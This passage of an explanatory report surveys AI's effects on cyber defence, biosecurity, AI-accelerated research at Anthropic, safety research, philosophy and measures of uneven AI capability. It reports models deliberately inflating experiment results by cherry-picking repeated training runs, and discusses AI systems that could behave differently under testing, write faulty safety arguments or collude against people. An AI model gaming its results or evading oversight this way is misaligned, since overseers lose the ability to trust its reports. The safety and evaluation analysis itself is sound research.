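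Suppose the programme lets defenders find 90% of flaws while attackers still find 50%. If defenders repair everything they find, 5% of flaws are open to attack, compared with 25% if both sides found half. If defenders repair only half of what they find, 27.5% are open, compared with 37.5%. The head start therefore cuts the share of open flaws by 20 percentage points when repairs keep up with discovery, but by only 10 when repairs are slow and half are unfinished.

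Defenders also need people to do the work. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users of these models still had to direct them and check their findings. Even so, according to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said such models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

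The head start lasts only until attackers get similar models. One possible source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. In its 2025 tests of cyber abilities, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and it later measured a shorter delay. AISI warns that these measurements do not predict how soon open-weight models will match more recent jumps like Mythos Preview's. If the delay is around six months, defenders have that long to fix the flaws the better model has found.

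### How quickly repairs reach users

Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

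These figures cover the repairs that developers release, but a repair protects only the people who install it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined known flaws in the equipment that connects organisations to the internet, and found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year, taking a median of 32 days. If *q* is 0.54, the share of flaws open to attack rises from 37% to 46% as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. After AISI's December result, the NCSC advised organisations to install repairs within hours and to connect less of their equipment to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

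AI can repair flaws as well as find them. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. If *q* were 0.8, as this result suggests, the share open to attack would fall from 30% to 25% as *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9. But the systems did not have to get their repairs installed in working organisations, where a hospital, for example, might have to agree to take its booking system offline.

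Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks such obstacles will let attackers gain more from AI than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all of an attacker's problems are technical. Defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, who want their AI agents to break the target, because an agent that breaks its own company's payroll system causes the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent.

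Evidence from late November gives some support to Chismon's view. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the attacks used a new kind of weakness. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the NCSC's statement three weeks earlier, because criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. But they do suggest that slow repair and poor basic security are currently a bigger problem than undiscovered flaws, although attacks that use undiscovered flaws are harder to detect.

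### HAWK

A product is easiest to fix before anyone depends on it. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

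Halving the strength of a key from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps an attacker needs to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it removed the flaw everywhere at once. In the formula's terms, *q* was 1. If HAWK had been in use for ten years, banks, browsers and governments would have had to replace it, and some would have taken years. A hostile government that found the flaw first could have kept it secret until HAWK was widely used. One case can't show how often AI will find such flaws in time, but it suggests an easy way to favour defence: have AI attack new designs before anyone adopts them.

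### Biology

Defenders have a harder job in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

The best evidence on how much AI helps attackers is mixed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by researchers at SecureBio and other organisations, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

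Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the true factor could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists or today's models.

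AI may also help attackers more than it helps people develop treatments. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

Even if AI could design a cure instantly, the cure would still have to be tested and manufactured. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. In its main trial, Moderna gave about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to catch the disease. Eventually 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group did. Better AI would not have made these infections happen sooner. Manufacturing also takes time, since giving two doses to eight billion people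 requires 16 billion doses, or 16 months of production at a billion a month.

Software makers, by contrast, can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. So AI could make *p* high in both fields while *q* stays much lower in biology. The most useful biological defences may therefore be those set up before an attack, such as screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air.

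### Whether defence wins in the end

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, disagreed about how far one can rely on defence. The magazine Asterisk published their conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, in April 2025.

Narayanan expects defenders to keep up if they get enough practice. He thinks safety measures should assume that any model may escape its developer's control, because a world that depends on containing dangerous models is unprepared when containment fails. If weak models spread first, he argues, people can build an "immune system" and strengthen it as models improve. He acknowledges the common argument that an attacker can automatically probe a million points and needs only one weakness, but replies that defenders have several layers of defence and can automate their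 searches too.

Cotra was unsure that defence would win. She pointed out that powerful AI systems with the wrong aims might cooperate against people, in which case defenders could not count on some AI systems to keep others in check. She also expected harmful uses to arrive early, because regulation and caution slow helpful uses but not illegal ones. Chismon later made a similar point about companies' defences.

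Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Cotra was about how much warning there would be of dangers from AI. Narayanan thought the dangers would probably grow gradually and that, if nobody saw them coming, the most likely reason would be a lack of measurement. Cotra thought they could emerge within a few years with little notice, especially if AI companies used their best systems mainly to build better ones.

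Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics. Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred to control the necessary materials, but accepted that some kind of pause in AI development might be justified if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. The 2026 trial with novices found nothing close to this.

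Narayanan also said he would change his mind if cybersecurity shifted in attackers' favour as AI became more capable. He saw no such shift in any field at the time. The events of 2026 are closer to what he described, but they are inconclusive. Attacking ability has jumped and AI-assisted attacks have increased, but developers have also repaired flaws faster than ever.

He suggested a better test. In 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked each other and defended themselves within seconds. AISI's December test included only an attacker, and the AI Cyber Challenge only defenders. AISI could rerun its hardest network with one copy of a model attacking it and another defending it, and repeat this with each new generation. If the attacking copy won more often each time, Narayanan would have his evidence.

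Such a contest would not address Cotra's worry about AI systems that cooperate against people, because it depends on the defending copy really trying to win. To rely on an AI defender, people would need a way to establish what it is trying to do, which is a task for safety research.

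## AI research, safety research and philosophy

AI may speed up the work of making AI more capable much more than the work of making it safe or deciding what to use it for. These are three points on one axis, which is what AI is used for. It takes time to find out what an AI system is trying to do, and developers may build stronger models faster than anyone can examine them.

An engineer who wants a model to write better code can change the training program in the evening, train a small model overnight and have it attempt a thousand programming problems by morning. Everything involved is digital, so nobody has to build a prototype or recruit patients. Developers also use the model in their own work, where they quickly find its faults. Agents have already beaten human experts at some AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as optimizing small language models, according to Kirgis, Kapoor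 and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

Some questions in safety research and philosophy can't be scored with an overnight test, such as whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has never arisen, or whether it can suffer.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

A small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

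METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

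METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI's help explains about 80% of the acceleration, in which case progress without that help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

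The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

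In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Part of each year's progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so research has to make up the difference.

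*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives rough figures from early 2025 for the pace of AI progress. Training compute was growing by a factor of 4.5 a year. Better algorithms made that compute go three times as far each year, and improvements after pretraining added another factor of three. Together, these were like multiplying training compute by 40.5 every year.

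Progress at twice that rate would multiply it by 40.5², or about 1,640. If extra compute still supplies a factor of 4.5, research has to supply a factor of about 365 instead of 9. Progress from research would then have to be 2.7 times as fast as before (log 365 / log 9).

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of progress from research is proportional to √(*LC*), where *L* is researchers' labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments. If *C* stays on its earlier path, making research 2.7 times as fast requires about seven times (2.7²) the labour. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of overall progress, assuming AI caused all of the acceleration.

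| Overall progress, relative to the earlier rate | Progress from research | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times (other companies' models included) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 4.4 times | 19 times |

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. That is close to the roughly 12-times speed-up Anthropic's staff informally report, but the table shows how much the answer depends on METR's uncertain estimate.

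In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

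### Engineering and ideas

AI looks less impressive in tests of whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then marked the results as if they were submissions to a leading AI conference.

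The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out faults, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

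The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of the projects.

Epoch's October test of invention relied on measured performance rather than opinions of a paper. The models had to match a human technique that lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the gain from the human technique, while Owen and Bye found that Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

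Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless method scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5% on average, and a researcher who sees only that run will think the method works. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would exaggerate their scores.

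Newer models that already knew the human technique still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are obstacles, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found the models' engineering adequate. The findings may differ because training a large model reliably takes harder engineering than Kirgis and colleagues' two projects did.

This is consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, because AI can still speed up people who supply the ideas. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature.

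The two tests are harder to reconcile with a tenfold increase in labour. Suppose a researcher spends 60 of every 100 hours on engineering and 40 on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the same work takes 46 hours, so she works 2.2 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, she would work only 2.5 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, she would have to finish everything, including the decisions, in ten hours.

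Faster engineering could, however, replace some judgement. A researcher who can try 50 ideas in a day has less need to guess which will work, if she has enough compute to run the experiments. Anthropic's internal models in October may also have had better judgement than the older models used in the two tests.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

Narayanan, who helped run the study of unpublished papers, doubts that automating research tasks will speed up progress as much as people expect. In a note on Anthropic's data, Narayanan sets aside the agents' poor judgement, because developers might soon fix it, and gives other reasons:

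- Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off.
- Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.
- AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, and this will limit the overall speed.

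METR's result is evidence against a strong version of this view, because it measures the models Anthropic produced rather than the number of tasks it automated. But the result is based on benchmarks, and Narayanan's first point is that output can rise without much benefit to users.

In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) treats AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, causes a sudden break. He welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people a chance to stay in control, and he thinks it would be better to regulate research processes that run without people than to limit compute.

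Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a better model raises research output by 30%. If the next improvement of the same size requires 20% more work, it will take 92% as long as the last one, and progress will accelerate. If it requires 40% more work, it will take 108% as long, and progress will slow down.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment makes full automation of AI research look much closer but is only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. AI has already sped up research without a matching increase in compute, which rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

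Judgement could be another bottleneck. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two kinds. One is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which a developer can check by training the larger model. The other is predicting whether a better score will make a model more useful in the real world. If AI improves equally fast at both, ronbodkin's forecast is that it will outperform top experts starting in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast at the second, the date is February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, so the dates mainly show how sensitive the forecast is to it.

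### Safety research with a score

Some safety research gives feedback as quickly as AI research does. In weak-to-strong training, for example, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise AI that knows more than they do. In 2023, OpenAI researchers scored methods by the share of the gap between the two models that they recovered:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's score, *c* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *s* is its score after training on the weak model's answers. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the method recovers three-quarters of the gap between *w* and *c*. A program can calculate this fraction for thousands of methods. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment in which a team of agents working on the problem reportedly improved on human results in a limited comparison.

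A quick score is only useful if it measures safety. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score, and found that around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. For instance, more capable models did better on a well-known test of truthfulness, whether or not anyone had tried to make them more honest. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, tracked capability much less closely. More capable models also had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which made them more dangerous.

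A company could therefore report rising safety scores without doing any safety research. A fairer measure would compare each model with others of similar ability. If models of a given capability usually score 60 on an honesty test, one that scores 66 has a six-point lead that capability alone doesn't explain.

Later tests measure properties that do not improve automatically, such as cheating, which showed no clear link with capability in AISI's exercises. Ordinary AI research may therefore be enough to improve models' knowledge of ethics, but developers have to work separately on how models behave.

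### Safety research without a score

A method that stops today's models from cheating may fail on a model that understands its tests well enough to behave differently during them. To prepare for that, researchers have to work out what such a model could hide and what evidence would rule it out. They can debate their answers but can't test them on models that don't exist yet.

Capabilities research has a way to catch bad work that conceptual safety research lacks. If an agent exaggerates the benefit of a new training technique, the company will probably find out when it uses the technique to train a larger model. But nobody may notice a persuasive but faulty argument that a model is safe until the model causes harm, and an AI with the wrong aims would have a reason to write one.

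Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

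Researchers can test a monitor by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor flags it, but no similar test shows that an explanation of a network is complete. Using AI to improve monitors rather than to explain networks may well be the best use of a safety team's time. If other teams do the same, though, AI will help most with the parts of safety research that are already easiest to measure.

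AI will speed up both AI research and safety research, so the gap between them depends on how much of each is engineering. Suppose engineering takes up 70% of AI research and 40% of safety research, and AI makes it ten times faster. AI research would then go 2.7 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. Companies could offset this by moving people and compute to safety or by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up. Chan and Huamani note that he did so while METR was measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

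### Dai's argument about philosophy

Even if an AI were perfectly safe, people would still have to decide what to do with it. Wei Dai argues that humanity may gain enormous technical power before it has settled its most important philosophical questions. If the British parliament of 1800 had been able to fix the laws of every future society, it would probably have kept slavery and denied women the vote, and no later generation could have changed those laws.

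In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai considers several ways to avoid such mistakes. People could solve the problems before they build advanced AI, build AI that can solve them, or stop technological progress until they have had time to think. He expects all of these to be difficult.

Dai often imagines an AI that wants to help its user but has to make decisions while events move very quickly: which alliances to join, whether to change its own design, how to treat other AI systems and how to respond to threats. The user may have no good answers. The AI might try to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought, but it might not be able to. Even a loyal AI could then waste most of the future's value by making philosophical mistakes on its user's behalf.

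### Skills and incentives

Whether philosophy keeps pace with technology will likely depend on how similar the necessary skills are and how strong the incentives are to automate each.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others. It has no laboratories, but neither does mathematics, and it advances through small contributions by thousands of people. If he is right, AI that becomes good at mathematics and physics should also become fairly good at philosophy.

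Dai thinks philosophy is different because nobody understands how it works. Mathematicians have axioms and rules of proof. Scientists have Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more starting weight. No computer can carry out the method in full, but it is a reasonable definition of ideal scientific reasoning. Philosophers have no comparable definition of good philosophy.

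This difference may matter less than Dai suggests. People did science for centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s, and language models learned to write without a formal theory of good writing. Philosophy may also look harder than it is because parts of it, such as physics and much of logic, became separate fields when people found reliable methods for them.

The incentives are more clearly uneven. A company can sell a faster chip or a new drug, but hardly anyone will pay for a correct theory of personal identity. Demand for philosophical answers could grow if the lack of them starts to block products, for example if courts have to decide whether a company may delete an AI that might be conscious.

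### Whether developers could train a model in philosophy

People can train AI to do philosophy, at least to some extent. Models still did worse than people on METR's test of philosophical arguments, but a test that can score models can also help train them.

Some philosophy consists of proofs. In population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles most people find plausible cannot all be true. AI could find many more results like this, and the proof checker Lean could check them. A person would still have to decide which principle to give up.

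A program can also test whether a model is consistent, for instance whether it gives the same answer to a moral dilemma when the dilemma is reworded. This would catch careless reasoning, but a model that consistently gave no weight to animal pain would pass.

For *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained language models on text from different centuries to test whether AI can keep up with changes in people's moral views. A developer could also use similar data to train a model only on text from before 1700 and reward it for reaching ideas that people later accepted. But there are few such changes to learn from, and the reward would favour agreement with present views, some of which could be as wrong as those held in 1700.

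Developers can already train models to do the critical part of philosophy, which is finding contradictions and bad arguments. They have a much weaker training signal for choosing among the positions that survive criticism. If they use human approval as the signal, the model may become better at persuading people of its philosophical views than at getting them right.

### A century of technology in a decade

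MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, so research effort will rise steeply once AI can do about as much of the work as humans do. METR's finding is in the same direction but smaller, since it concerns one company and a doubling in AI progress, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a tenfold speed-up across technology.

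If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. They compare this to living through the changes of the past century while awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Robert F. Kennedy later thought that deciding within a day would have been much riskier.

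AI is expected to bring the largest gains to fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Philosophy needs no experiments, so by this standard it should speed up a lot. Its obstacles are the lack of a good way to score answers and the time people need to understand and accept them. An AI could write a sound argument about the rights of digital minds in a minute, but a country might take years to debate it, and some people would have good reason to distrust a conclusion they couldn't follow.

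AI advisers could help people decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving every problem to them. People will have to make some decisions before good advisers exist, and some early choices will be hard to reverse. For example, the first law on who may own a digital mind could set a precedent long before anyone knows whether such a mind can suffer.

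## How many separate axes the evidence shows

Philosophy is hard to automate partly because nobody has a good way to score the answers. The same problem slows progress on some safety research and most other judgement tasks, so the catalogue's twelve axes may include one axis under several names. Researchers can look for such overlaps by seeing whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. They can also see whether tasks that are hard to check tend to be long, physical or lacking in data.

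### The jaggedness index

Both approaches need a measure of how uneven a model is. Morris and colleagues compare the model with people on each task, using a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Any *z* beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, is clipped to that limit. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these clipped z-scores across all the tasks. It is zero if the model has the same clipped z-score on every task.

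The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. The AIME is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | People's average | People's standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |
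| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

But the newer model had little room to improve on mathematics. A perfect AIME score gives a *z* of only 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a *J* of 0.47 and would look slightly jagged only because people find one test easier than the other.

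The choice of human baseline also affects *J*. The mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for the AIME by doing well in an earlier competition. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. *J* would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

Clipping stops one extreme result from dominating the index, but it can also hide a growing gap. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above the human average at mathematics and exactly average at judging arguments, which gives it a *J* of 1.5. If its successor is 10 standard deviations above the human average at mathematics and still average at judging arguments, its *J* is also 1.5.

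Gans suggests a different measure, the standard deviation of a system's error rates divided by their average. If a system gets 2% of delivery questions and 20% of refund requests wrong, this ratio is 0.82. Halving both error rates leaves the system just as uneven by this measure, although the gap between them falls from 18 percentage points to 9.

Neither measure is the correct one, because ability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. One way around this is to measure gaps in months of delay.

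### One general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for humans in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

Researchers usually look for a general factor in AI with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, this component explains a share (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variation. For five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 84%. Even five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, so studies that use few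 benchmarks tend to find a larger general factor.

Early studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts these two results and attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation.

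Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used a broader set of benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half the variation. The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but bad at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. It is called "Claudiness" because Claude models were at one end, with GPT-5 at the other.

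Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Claudiness is weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If abilities are separate, those that few customers pay for, such as philosophical judgement, could fall far behind.

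Comparing models released years apart also makes the general factor look stronger. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find high correlations whatever the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports, with this caveat, a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

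In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in studies of people. To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer then subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, and the share fell to 77%. Models that score higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

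The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following six months and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the last figure comes from only four models, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

After Krakauer removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of specialised abilities. That average could arise without specialised abilities, because removing the shared part of five equally related tests leaves correlations of −0.25 anyway. The better evidence for specialised abilities is that two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. One pair was hard mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other was school arithmetic and short programming problems.

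### Four axes when people take the tests

These studies compare models only with each other. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale can't rank people and models together, because most people find abstract puzzles easy but have to guess at graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

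The study therefore gives each person or model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*)

where *g* is the score from guessing, each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, *b* is its difficulty, and *S* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

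| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Ahead of every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably ahead of average adults, behind experts |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge tests | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on them |

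The lead in science probably reflects broad recall more than research ability. The position on puzzles may be out of date, because the study predates GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

The number of axes, four, is also uncertain. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, so the researchers had to add assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. In those runs, the best models were still behind average adults on puzzles.

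The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. That may be reasonable for a written test, but an agent that plans well but forgets its instructions may fail completely at a real job. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but could not get it to converge on a solution.

### Why a general factor allows large gaps

A strong general factor might seem to show that AI isn't very jagged, but the two are compatible. Suppose people average 50 on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 20, and two models get these invented scores:

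| | Proving theorems | Judging arguments | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 (*z* = −0.5) | 10 (*z* = −2.0) | 0.75 |
| Newer model | 90 (*z* = 2.0) | 20 (*z* = −1.5) | 1.75 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests, so the scores are perfectly correlated and the general factor explains all the variation. Yet the gap relative to people has more than doubled. Any two models give a perfect correlation if both scores rise, but so would a hundred models whose scores lay on the line between these two.

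Principal component analysis misses the gap because it rescales every test's scores to the same average and spread. The original average would show that models are bad at judging arguments, and the original spread would show that they are improving slowly. Only the models' order and relative distances on each test remain. A general factor therefore means that the same models lead on both tests, not that AI is equally good at both or improving equally fast.

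### What benchmarks leave out

The analyses also can't find an axis on which the benchmarks barely differ. As Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out, most benchmarks cover only work that is quick to score automatically. No component can therefore show how models do on work that is hard to check.

Benchmarks also cover a narrow range of subjects. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding, although related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs. They built separate benchmarks for 143 work activities from questions people had asked chatbots, and found that ten models ranked in a similar order on most of these benchmarks.

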